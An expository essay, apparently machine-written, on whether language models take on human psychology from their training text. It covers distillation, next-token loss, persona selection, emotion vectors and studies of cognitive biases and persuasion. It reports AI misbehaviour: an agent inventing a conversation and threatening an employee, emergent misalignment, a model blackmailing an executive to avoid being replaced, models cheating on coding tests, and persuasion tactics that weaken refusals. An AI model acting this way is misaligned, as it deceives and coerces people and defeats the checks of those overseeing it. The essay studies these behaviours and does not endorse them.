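# Human-like psychology in language models as a copy learned from human text: what transfers, what model size allows, and where it fails

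## What it means to distil people's psychology from their writing

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from text that people wrote. They show some of the biases that psychologists measure in human subjects, use the language of emotion, and occasionally describe themselves as if they had bodies. One explanation for these resemblances is that training on human writing copies part of the writers' psychology into the model, a process some researchers call distillation.

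Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports an odd example. For about a month, one of the company's Claude models, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, while staff of a partner firm, Andon Labs, did the physical work. On 31 March 2025 the model made up a conversation about restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to take the restocking elsewhere. Overnight it wrote that it had signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

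The model had no instruction to behave this way. Its prompt described it as a digital agent and explained that humans would handle physical tasks, but also called it the "owner" of the business and gave it a name and a home office. In most text, an owner with a home office is a person. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand exactly what triggered the episode. A single incident, under a prompt that may have nudged the model towards a human role, can't establish where such behaviour comes from.

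In *The persona selection model*, a summary for lay readers, Anthropic makes the more general claim that developers don't have to work to instil human-like behaviour, because it "appears to be the default". The company also acknowledges there that it trains Claude to be conversational and warm, so some of the likeness is deliberate. Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), add in *The Persona Selection Model* that they know of nothing in Claude's later training that would directly reward expressions of distress or joy. They are well placed to know, but outsiders mostly can't check, and rewards can have unintended side effects.

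### How developers make a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this as p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), where xᵢ is the token at position i. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

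A neural network computes the probabilities using its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has many billions of them. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets most of what they encode. The training program takes a passage written by a person, has the model assign probabilities to the next token, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the token the writer used more probable. It repeats this across trillions of tokens from websites, books, articles and forum threads.

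The result is a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further. It continues documents and has no fixed character, so it may follow a question with an answer, another question, or the rest of a short story in which someone asked the question. Developers can get it to act as a crude assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful "Assistant", since the most likely continuation is then a helpful reply.

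Post-training is everything developers do to a model's parameters after pretraining to turn the base model into a product. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of good replies, and reinforcement learning, which makes replies more likely when they earn a high score. Models learn from human writing mostly in pretraining. If an assistant shows a human habit that developers did not aim for in post-training, pretraining is the first place to look for the source, though the habit could also be a side effect of post-training.

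### Distillation with and without the teacher's probabilities

Distillation has an older and stricter meaning. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer what a large network had learned to a small one that takes less compute to run. They started from the idea that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers carry information. A network that sorts pictures gives each picture a probability for every category. It may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. These probabilities show how the large network, called the teacher, relates cars to trucks and to vegetables, which the correct label, "BMW", does not.

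So they trained the small network, the student, to match the teacher's probabilities ("soft targets") as well as or instead of the correct labels ("hard targets"). Very small probabilities have almost no influence on training, so they first flattened the distribution. A network produces a raw score z for each category, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by the formula

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

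where T is a "temperature". At T = 1 this is the ordinary output; a higher T brings the unlikely categories up to where the student can learn from them.

On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the normal way, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training. They corrected one number afterwards, the network's built-in estimate of how common 3s are, and it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

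Human writers supply nothing of the kind. When somebody writes "I was furious", the page doesn't record that "annoyed" came a close second. Roger Dearnaley (2025), in *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes pretraining as distilling human intelligence into a model and deals with this gap in a footnote. He grants that it is no true distillation, because the people who wrote the web "do not expose logits" for the words they considered and rejected. He means the looser sense, in which one trains a system on another's output in order to copy its capabilities. For psychology the definition has to stretch a little further, to tendencies as well as abilities: distillation is training one system on another's output so that it acquires the other's abilities and tendencies. Here the teacher is people and the output is their text. (Not quite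 all of it. As Andreas notes, automated processes wrote some of the text that models learn from.)

With enough writers, a student that sees only the words people chose can still learn how likely each word is among people in the aggregate. Suppose that in a certain context 70 per cent of writers would put "furious" and 30 per cent "annoyed". A soft target would give the student both figures, while a hard target gives it one word per passage. With a hard target, the penalty on each passage is −log q(word), where q is the probability the student gave to the word. Averaged over many such passages, the penalty is −0.7 log q(furious) − 0.3 log q(annoyed). This is the same penalty that the soft target would impose, and it is lowest when the student's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

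Long passages almost never recur word for word, so the model has to pool similar contexts, and which contexts count as similar depends on the network. Pooling can't recover how each person chooses words. If "furious" appears seven times in ten, every writer may choose it 70% of the time, or seven writers in ten may always choose it while the other three never do. The text would look the same in both cases. Unless the surrounding text reveals who is writing, the model can learn the 70/30 split without learning which writers made which choice or how they arrived at it.

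### How the idea developed

The idea is older than the use of the word "distil" for it. In September 2022, a writer using the name janus published "Simulators", an essay that argued for distinguishing the model that predicts text from the characters that appear in its predictions. Andreas made a related argument that December. Writers' beliefs and aims shape their text, so a model that can infer them from the opening of a document will predict the rest better. He claimed that models of the time sometimes formed partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that these representations then influenced what the models wrote. He added that neither claim makes the models human-like in any general sense, and that a model trained on text by people who contradict each other has no beliefs of its own, only those of whichever writer it is currently modelling.

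Dearnaley argued more boldly in January 2025 that models pick up self-interest from the evolved creatures who wrote their training text. His wording shifts between capability and tendency. He writes that a base model acquires the capability for deceit, laziness and greed, which is hard to dispute, since a model that couldn't write a greedy character would be bad at predicting novels. Whether it also tends to act greedily when nobody has asked for a greedy character is a separate, empirical question.

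In February 2026, Marks and colleagues named and defended the view that post-training picks out and refines one of the characters a base model can already simulate. They didn't claim the idea was original, and credited Andreas and janus, among others. In May 2026, *Constitutional AI Alignment* (Dearnaley, 2026) used the phrase "an LLM whose behavior is distilled from ours" in passing, as a premise. In under four years, the claim that models sometimes infer part of a writer's state of mind had become the claim that their behaviour is a copy of human behaviour, which needs much more evidence.

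### What the copy could contain

The claim that a model has absorbed human psychology can mean any of three things. The weakest version is that models reproduce what people say, so that their answers to a survey question match people's answers in proportion and phrasing. A stronger version is that models reproduce how people behave in new situations, where there is no existing text to echo. The strongest is that models reproduce the processes behind the behaviour, so that a model with a human bias has it for the same reason humans do.

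A model playing a shopper can write like a real customer without behaving like one. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) separates communicative fidelity, which is how closely the simulated customer's writing resembles a real customer's, from decision fidelity, which is how closely its movement towards or away from buying matches that of real customers given the same conversation so far. The paper also requires the match to hold separately for people who went on to buy and people who didn't, because a simulator that is too eager to buy in one group and not eager enough in the other can look realistic on average.

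Predicting how a particular person will respond to new situations is even harder. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reviews work on "digital twins", models given a detailed record of one real person. One well-known set of twins reached an individual accuracy of 0.717, or 87.7 per cent of the human ceiling, although their answers varied much less than people's do. The answers of digital twins correlated with those of their human counterparts at only about 0.20 on new material, which accounts for some 4 per cent of the variance, and they drifted towards the population average. This makes the twins poor predictors of a particular person in new situations, but it doesn't show that the models fail to behave as people *typically* do.

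Fidelity is how closely a model's behaviour matches people's, but the term is only useful if one specifies what is being matched. Population fidelity is a match to the spread of behaviour in a group, individual fidelity is a match to particular people, and process fidelity is a match to the steps by which people get from a situation to a response. Early studies gave models the backgrounds of real people and reproduced the opinions of many subgroups, which the researchers called "algorithmic fidelity". Despite its name, this is population fidelity and isn't evidence about the algorithms that produce the opinions.

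A model that matches a population more closely can be worse at predicting the individuals in it. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question and 60 say yes. A model that plays each person in turn, giving 60 yeses and 40 noes at random, matches the population exactly but agrees with individuals only 52 per cent of the time on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that answers yes for everybody is right about 60 per cent of the individuals, but it overestimates the share of the population that says yes by 40 percentage points.

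A simulation can match a group more closely than it matches the individuals in it. In one media task in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), giving a large model fuller profiles of the people brought its predicted distribution closer to the truth, but its accuracy about individuals fell. Simulating more people made the estimates steadier but did not reduce their bias. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) compared simulated office routines with real ones on 13 distributions. On all 13, the error looked smaller after averaging across people than when computed for each person separately.

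A model can match a human population in some respects but not others. *Population Fidelity* (2026) scores models on adaptability and structure as well as accuracy, because models can tie on accuracy and differ on the other two. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) checks, among other things, whether traits go together among simulated people as they do among real ones. For example, a model could get the shares of anxious and cautious people right but miss that anxious people also tend to be cautious.

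Process fidelity needs different evidence. In an old puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. A model that gives the ten-cent answer makes the same mistake, but perhaps only because its training text contains so many discussions of the puzzle. *Imperfectly Imperfect* sorts answers to such questions into correct, intuitive but wrong, and other, and compares the mix with people's. This is more informative than comparing scores, since two groups can fail equally often in different ways, but it is still indirect evidence. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) calls simulations merely "phenomenal" if they reproduce a pattern without conveying anything about its mechanism, and points out that a well-chosen prompt can force the desired behaviour.

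Psychologists who want to claim that a model shares mechanisms with people have to intervene on the model. Under *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), a model used to simulate people mainly has to produce output that corresponds to human data, but researchers who treat a model as a cognitive model have to test specific, falsifiable hypotheses by manipulating it. Finding a human-looking structure inside the network isn't enough, because the structure may have little effect on the model's answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examined how one model represents demographic identity and found that, in some places, the internal arrangement of groups was faithful to the real one. Changing the identity represented inside the network moved the model's answers only slightly, and the attributes with the most faithful arrangement were not reliably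 the ones that affected its answers.

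## How next-word prediction can copy a writer's tendencies

During pretraining, the training program checks only how much probability the model gave to each word that a person wrote, without any reference to moods, biases or self-interest. If the model picks up human tendencies at this stage, it does so because they help it predict words, and how much they help depends on how the program scores a prediction.

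### The part of the loss that training can remove

The penalty on each token is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, so a token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, and a token with a probability of one quarter has a surprisal of two. The average surprisal over a body of text is the cross-entropy loss, which pretraining minimises.

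Let p(x) be how often people write x as the next token in a given context, and q(x) the probability the model gives it. The average loss in that context splits into two parts:

−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

The sum that contains only p is the entropy of the text. It measures how unpredictable people's choices are, even to someone who knows exactly how often they make each one. The sum that contains both p and q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human distribution and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Training changes q by changing the model's parameters, but it can't change p because people have already written the text. So training can in principle reduce the divergence to zero, while the entropy doesn't change.

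The earlier split of 70 per cent "furious" and 30 per cent "annoyed" has an entropy of about 0.88 bits. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has a loss of exactly 1 bit, of which 0.12 is divergence. A model that is too sure of "furious", at 90 per cent, does worse, with a loss of 1.10 bits. Training can bring either of them down to 0.88. (A model that sees the same passages many times can go lower on those passages by memorising them, but this doesn't help it with new ones.)

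Every regularity in human writing that the model has missed adds to the divergence between its probabilities and those of human text. This includes spelling and grammar, and any habit of mind that affects what people write, whether admirable or not, such as blaming others for one's own mistakes. A single tendency may account for very little of the total, though, and a small network may not have room for it. The divergence also compares only probabilities, so it doesn't penalize a model that matches human frequencies through a process unlike a human's.

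### Inferring the writer from the words

People differ, so it is useful to treat a body of text as a mixture of writers:

p(text) = Σ p(writer) p(text | writer)

The probability of a text is a sum over kinds of writer, in which each kind contributes how common it is multiplied by how likely such a writer is to produce the text. A "writer" here means a person in a particular state of mind, so a woman who is cheerful on Monday and furious on Tuesday counts as two writers. Andreas gives a more detailed version, in which people with various beliefs and desires form an intention to communicate, and that intention produces the words.

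For the next word, the mixture becomes

p(next word | words so far) = Σ p(writer | words so far) p(next word | words so far, writer)

and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies the weights:

p(writer | words so far) = p(writer) p(words so far | writer) / p(words so far)

The earlier words in a text constrain the next word directly, through grammar and subject matter, and are also evidence about who is writing.

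Consider an unfinished hotel review: "We waited forty minutes at the desk and nobody apologised. The room was dirty. They obviously keep the good ones for people who book direct. I have asked twice for a refund and". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that annoyed guests write 20 per cent of reviews and contented guests the other 80. Suppose also that 30 per cent of annoyed guests would open with a complaint like this one, against 2 per cent of contented guests. Before the opening sentence, the chance that the writer is annoyed is 0.2. After it, the chance is

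(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.79

Suppose that after "The room was", annoyed guests write "dirty" 40 per cent of the time and contented ones 2 per cent. A model that ignores what the review's opening reveals about the guest's mood puts the chance that the guest is annoyed at 0.2, so it gives "dirty" a probability of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 0.096. A model that uses the opening raises the chance of annoyance to 0.79 and gives "dirty" a probability of 0.79 × 0.4 + 0.21 × 0.02, or 0.32. If the next word is "dirty", its surprisal is 3.4 bits for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The second model has the higher surprisal when the next word is something else, such as "lovely". Averaged over all reviews with this kind of opening, and counting only whether the next word is "dirty", the second model's surprisal is still about 0.28 bits lower, which equals the divergence of the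 first model's prediction from the true probabilities.

The rest of the review gives evidence about the guest's beliefs and aims. The third sentence shows that the guest thinks the hotel favours some guests over others, so a later accusation of bad faith is more likely than a remark about an overworked receptionist. The request for a refund shows what the guest wants, so "and" will probably be followed by "nobody has replied" rather than a description of the breakfast.

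This also shows how a bias could get into a model. Perhaps hotels with slow front desks have dirtier rooms, or perhaps annoyed guests judge the same room more harshly. Either way, "dirty" is more common after a complaint about the desk, and a model has to reproduce that link to lower its loss. When the model later writes a review, it will tend to follow a complaint about the desk with a complaint about the room. If the link came partly from guests judging unfairly, the model has copied that too, and nothing in the text marks it as unfair.

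Andreas tested the reasoning on an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its imaginary authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, without labelling the authors. A simple statistical classifier could identify the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal state early in an article. When he started the network in the average state for one type, 89 per cent of what it generated fitted that type. The network had learned that individual articles were mostly consistent, even though the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself.

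Radford and colleagues found a similar result with real reviews in a 2017 experiment, which Andreas also describes. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. A single artificial neuron came to track whether a review was favourable, with 92 per cent accuracy, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. The experiment shows that a network trained only to predict text can learn a variable for the writer's attitude, although this variable is much simpler than a guest's grievances and many of the generated reviews were barely grammatical.

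When a model generates text, its own words become evidence about who is writing. Andreas gives the opening "The best evidence that rutabagas are". If the model happens to pick "sentient" next, a plausible continuation has to come from somebody who believes rutabagas are sentient, even though the model wasn't committed to such a writer at the start. The model also doesn't always keep the writer consistent. In another of his examples, a model wrote that the narrator never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, and then that her mother always made it for her as a child.

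### From many characters to one assistant

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues applies the same reasoning to assistants. On this account, pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, the characters it can simulate: real people, fictional ones, and AI systems real and imagined. Post-training then acts as evidence about one of them, the Assistant. For each training example, a request x with a reply y, personas that would have answered x with y become more probable, and personas that would have answered differently become less so. In the notation above,

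p(persona | training examples) ∝ p(persona) p(replies | requests, persona)

The outcome is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. Marks and colleagues leave open whether personas explain everything an assistant does after heavy reinforcement learning.

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that training on a narrow behaviour will make the Assistant more like the sort of person who behaves that way. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to insert security flaws into code. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Another model, trained on archaic names for birds, answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of American states as 38. The bird names and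 the number of states are connected because a person who uses those names probably lived when there were fewer states.

Developers can largely prevent emergent misalignment by changing the training prompts to ask explicitly for insecure code, while keeping the code itself the same. This result fits the persona account well, because writing bad code on request is no sign of malice. It is harder to explain if learning to write insecure code is itself what corrupts the model.

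A reader who replied to the post on an online forum objected that either outcome of the insecure-code experiment would have supported the theory. Most people who write insecure code are careless or badly taught, and few are malicious, so if the model had stayed benign, the reader argued, supporters would have said the theory predicted this. The reader wanted supporters to register their predictions before seeing the results.

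One of the post's authors answered that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness. In each one, the model fills in a few missing lines of a program, and those lines contain a vulnerability. By the author's estimate, about a sixth of the examples add an unrequested command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. The author also argued that it doesn't matter how rare malicious programmers are, because the claim is only that malicious behaviour becomes more common than it was in the same model before training. In reply to the objection about hindsight, the author said that emergent misalignment was one of the results that first led them to think in terms of personas. The reader still held that lazy programmers write such code every day, but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away.

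The author is right about the direction of the effect. Under Bayes' rule, malice becomes more probable if malicious people are likelier than others to write such code, however rare they are. But the theory doesn't give the size of the effect, which depends on how well "malicious", "incompetent" and "sarcastic" each predict the training examples. Nobody has measured this for the personas inside a model, so a weak effect, or perhaps none, would also have been easy to reconcile with the theory. The bird names are better evidence because hardly anyone uses them today, so the opposite result would have been hard to reconcile with it.

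The evidence from everyday behaviour is weaker. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Marks and colleagues take this as a sign that the Assistant draws on human personas, but people nearly always write about human biology in these terms, so a model that had only copied the phrasing would do the same. In a stronger example, they started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing a secret goal, and let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI catastrophe. It is hard to see how post-training would have taught it that goal. This shows that the model draws on such writing when it portrays a scheming AI, but because the opening they wrote already included a secret goal, it doesn't show that the model normally schemes.

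Researchers have also looked for personas inside the network by identifying "features", patterns in its activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Marks and colleagues report that one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active both when the Assistant faces an ethical dilemma and in stories about characters who face one. Features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm respond to people who display those traits in ordinary text, and artificially activating these features made the Assistant display the traits too. In GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

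These results suggest that post-training reuses much of what pretraining built, but they don't rule out that it also adds something. Marks and colleagues mention one study in which just under 1 per cent of the features were specific to the post-trained model, many of them concerned with things like refusing requests. They also warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would overestimate their share.

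### Representations of emotion

If knowing that a writer is angry or desperate helps predict the next word, a network trained to predict it should represent anger or desperation internally. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, fed the stories back through the network and recorded its activations, the numbers its artificial neurons take on as they process text. They then extracted a characteristic pattern of activations for each emotion, which they call an emotion vector.

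The researchers tested whether such a vector responds to more than emotional words by using prompts that differed only in a number. In one, a user reports having taken some Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose towards a life-threatening amount, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. The vectors also track the emotions of whoever is most relevant at that point in the text, such as a character during a story, and may return to the Assistant's emotions afterwards.

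The researchers then changed the representations directly by adding a vector to the network's activations as it ran, a technique called steering. They first did this with a list of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Steering with a pleasant emotion while the model read an option made the model more likely to choose that option.

In another test, the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs, though Anthropic says the released model rarely does this. Steering towards "desperate" or reducing "nervous" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. A moderate amount of "angry" also raised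 the rate, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

The researchers found much the same with programming tasks that had no honest solution. The "desperate" vector grew more active with each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered a cheat that would pass the tests, and subsided once the cheat had worked. Steering the model towards "desperate" made it cheat more, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed methodical and showed no sign of emotion. So the vector must do more than make the model use emotional words.

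Some of these effects resemble human behavior, since angry people also damage their own interests and nerves also hold people back. But steering forces the network into a state it may never reach by itself, and the results show only that these internal patterns influence what the model does. Anthropic stresses that the results don't show whether the model feels anything. They also don't show that desperation affects the model through the same steps as in people, which process fidelity would require.

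According to Anthropic, the emotion vectors come from pretraining, while post-training changes how readily they activate. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training strengthened "broody" and "reflective" and weakened "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) supports the claim about pretraining. It tested nine small open models, five of them base models, and steering moved all nine in the expected direction. Steering towards calm had almost the same measured effect in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 (423 and 438 on the paper's scale). The smallest model, GPT-2, has 124 million parameters, so a network doesn't have to be large to have usable representations of emotion.

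*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that such representations are consistent across datasets and languages, though steering was less effective in Hindi than in the other languages. It did not track how they form during pretraining, which requires copies of a model saved during training. The blackmail result has a partial parallel in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. In *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, a case study posted on a web forum, the model chose blackmail about two-thirds of the time on a single prompt. Steering it along a direction from calm to desperate raised or lowered this rate. Steering along the direction that marked the decision itself gave little control over the behavior.

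### Predicting people without resembling them

A network might predict people well using a much cruder method than the mixture of writers. In the hotel review, a model could raise the probability of "dirty" because the word often follows complaints about apologies. A table of word associations would give the same 0.32 and the same loss without representing an annoyed guest. Even the classifier in Andreas's encyclopedia experiment may only have detected which propositions had just appeared in the network's input.

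A model that relies on separate word associations and one that tracks a writer's emotion with a single variable should behave differently when the familiar words are missing. The Tylenol prompts test this by increasing a number, which is not an emotional word, although large doses presumably also appear near alarmed language in the training text. Steering provides stronger evidence for a shared variable, because a single pattern affects choices as different as blackmail and cheating at programming. It is also reasonable to expect networks to learn such patterns, because one variable for annoyance can improve predictions of thousands of words and takes up less room than a separate association for each. But a network can use both methods, and success with one emotion doesn't show that the model handles every other tendency in the same way.

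Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a person can take more ability than being one. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. Whoever compiled the list could pick the primes first and multiply them, which is easy, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes. An author may also spend hours on a paragraph that the model has to predict in one pass. When the model predicts the results section of a scientific paper, it has to predict findings that the scientists themselves may not have foreseen.

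People make errors, and training pushes a language model to predict those errors, which may require knowing more than the person who makes them. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows a man well enough to guess his mistakes and perform them on stage, though she is less error-prone than he is. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if these models ended up thinking as humans do, because predicting people is a different and harder task than being a person.

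Several readers accepted the premise but disputed the conclusion. One said that being human has no upper limit of difficulty either, since a cleverer person would do it better, and that how a system thinks depends on whether its task is different, not on whether it is harder. Yudkowsky's defenders read him as claiming only that the training objective keeps favouring improvement beyond human ability. That is true, because the loss can still fall whenever a better guess about the next word is possible. But an actual network, with limited size and training, may not get anywhere near the best possible predictions, and it may use human-like shortcuts on the way.

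The title of Yudkowsky's post also suggests a sharper opposition than there is. A reader of the post quoted janus's "Simulators", which had already described the training objective as prediction, so a predictor can also be a simulator. The actress comparison still matters for the bat-and-ball puzzle. A model might be able to work out that the answer is five cents but answer ten because most writers would. One could ask the model to answer as a careful mathematician and see whether the error goes away, but the result would be hard to interpret because people also do better when told to be careful.

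## Which human tendencies have been measured in language models

The bat-and-ball puzzle is too famous to reveal much about a model trained on most of the internet. Psychologists have hundreds of other experiments, and since about 2022 they and computer scientists have been running them on language models. The experiments below cover reasoning, retelling stories, giving in to persuasion, changing one's mind after writing an essay, and filling in personality questionnaires. Models produced recognisably human results in all of them, but the match is much closer in some than in others. Some of the results come from models from before 2025, and these show what training on human text could produce at the time but are weak evidence about current assistants.

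### Judging an argument by its conclusion

People often accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. For example, "All lawyers own suits; some people who own suits are rich; therefore some lawyers are rich" sounds fine because its conclusion is true, but it is invalid, since every rich suit-owner could be a banker. The flaw is easy to see if "rich" is replaced with "under five years old", although the logical form is the same. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1983 experiment in which people accepted invalid arguments about 90 per cent of the time when the conclusion was believable.

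Lampinen and colleagues gave new problems of this kind to people recruited online and to five models from 2022 and 2023 (Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5). Some conclusions were believable, some were not, and some contained only nonsense words. The people and all five models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one, mainly because they tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the answers of most people and three of the models depended more on the logic. The answers of Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 depended mainly on content whether or not the conclusion was believable.

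The researchers also used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right cards to turn over are the D and the 7, but people tend to choose the D and the 3. They do much better with a familiar social rule, such as a minimum drinking age. Everyone in the study had to pick exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being right. Overall, the human participants did no better than chance. Only the slowest 15 per cent, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only on realistic rules.

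The models also did better on realistic rules, though the difference was only marginally significant for two of the models. They were generally more accurate than people and more affected by content. They also made different mistakes, being less likely than people to pick the two cards the rule mentions and more likely to pick the equivalent of the F, which has no bearing on the rule. A third task was so easy that content made no significant difference to accuracy for either people or models.

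Models resembled people on individual problems, not just on average. Among arguments of the same type, models tended to get the same ones wrong as people did. On the arguments and the easy task, but not the cards, the models were also less confident on problems that took people longer, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem and whether the answer was right. This is a small piece of evidence about process, because it connects the models' probabilities to how hard people have to work. But an awkwardly worded problem could slow people down and lower a model's confidence for unrelated reasons.

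Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations. Models may copy faulty inferences that people wrote down, or models and people may develop the same bias independently. The second could happen because most of what people encounter and write about is believable, so relying on belief usually helps people to be right and helps models to predict text. The bias would then come from human text without being a copy of a human bias. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, but it does show that the bias doesn't depend on post-training, since the base models also had it.

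Models looked less human on other reasoning tests of the period. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models tasks from cognitive psychology. The models often reasoned badly, but many of their wrong answers were not the ones people typically give, and their responses were inconsistent. Many later chat models no longer make the classic intuitive errors. So there is good evidence for human-like belief bias in models, but not for human-like reasoning errors in general.

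### Retelling stories

When people pass a story from one person to the next, as in the game of telephone, they tend to retain bad events better than good ones, and gossip about an affair with a professor better than a remark about the weather. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, repeated five of these experiments with the version of ChatGPT available on 9 January 2023. They asked it to shorten a story, then to shorten its own summary, for three steps in total. They ran five chains for each study and counted how much of each kind of content remained.

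ChatGPT showed the human bias every time, but the size of the bias varied widely. It kept about 6 percentage points more of the details that fit a gender stereotype (a wife cooks for her husband's boss) than of those that don't (she goes out for drinks first). The difference was about 12 points for negative over positive events, 32 for social over other information, and 52 for threats over other statements about a product. In two invented creation myths, it favoured the kinds of detail that people favour, such as hairs turning into spiders, by about 8 points. ChatGPT also gave a negative interpretation to most ambiguous events, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft.

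The product test produced the largest effect, which is also the least surprising. It presents its statements as advice for a friend who is thinking of buying something, such as running shoes. Anyone shortening that advice would keep the warning about sprained ankles and drop the one about the smell. ChatGPT may simply have been summarising sensibly, which people also do, but that is less interesting than a bias. The stereotype effect is harder to explain this way, but it is also the smallest.

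Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that ChatGPT differed from people in two details. It kept more gossip than other social information, while people had kept both equally well. In the original stereotype study, people early in the chain kept more of the details that broke the stereotype, and a bias toward details that fit it emerged only over the whole chain. ChatGPT showed that bias from its first summary. People's biases can arise when they notice, remember or choose to pass on information. ChatGPT had the whole story in its input and did not have to remember it, so it could reach the same result as the human chains without going through the same steps.

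### Giving in to persuasion

In his book *Influence*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini listed principles that make people more likely to say yes. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), which Cialdini co-wrote, tested these principles on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with requests it should refuse, such as insulting the user. Over 28,000 conversations, the principles raised compliance from about 33 to 72 per cent. The researchers now call the study preliminary.

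*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, May 2026) reports a larger study by the same researchers. They tested three models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each request was for help making one of six regulated substances, which the researchers chose because models sometimes refused and sometimes didn't. Every prompt that used a principle of persuasion had a control of similar length, tone and context that left the principle out. Across 126,000 conversations, compliance was 35.3 per cent with the control prompts and 51.3 per cent with the persuasive ones.

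| Principle | What people tend to do | Compliance without it | Compliance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Defer to experts and officials | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | Act in line with what they have already agreed to | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Help people who praise or resemble them | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | Return favours | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Want what will soon run out | 54% | 63% |
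| Social proof | Do what others do | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | Favour members of their own group | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose for all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19 of them. This is the best-replicated effect in this section. It appeared in models from three companies, on a kind of request that all three train their models to refuse. The models sometimes detected the attempt to persuade them, and one model's written reasoning included a remark that the user was trying to butter it up.

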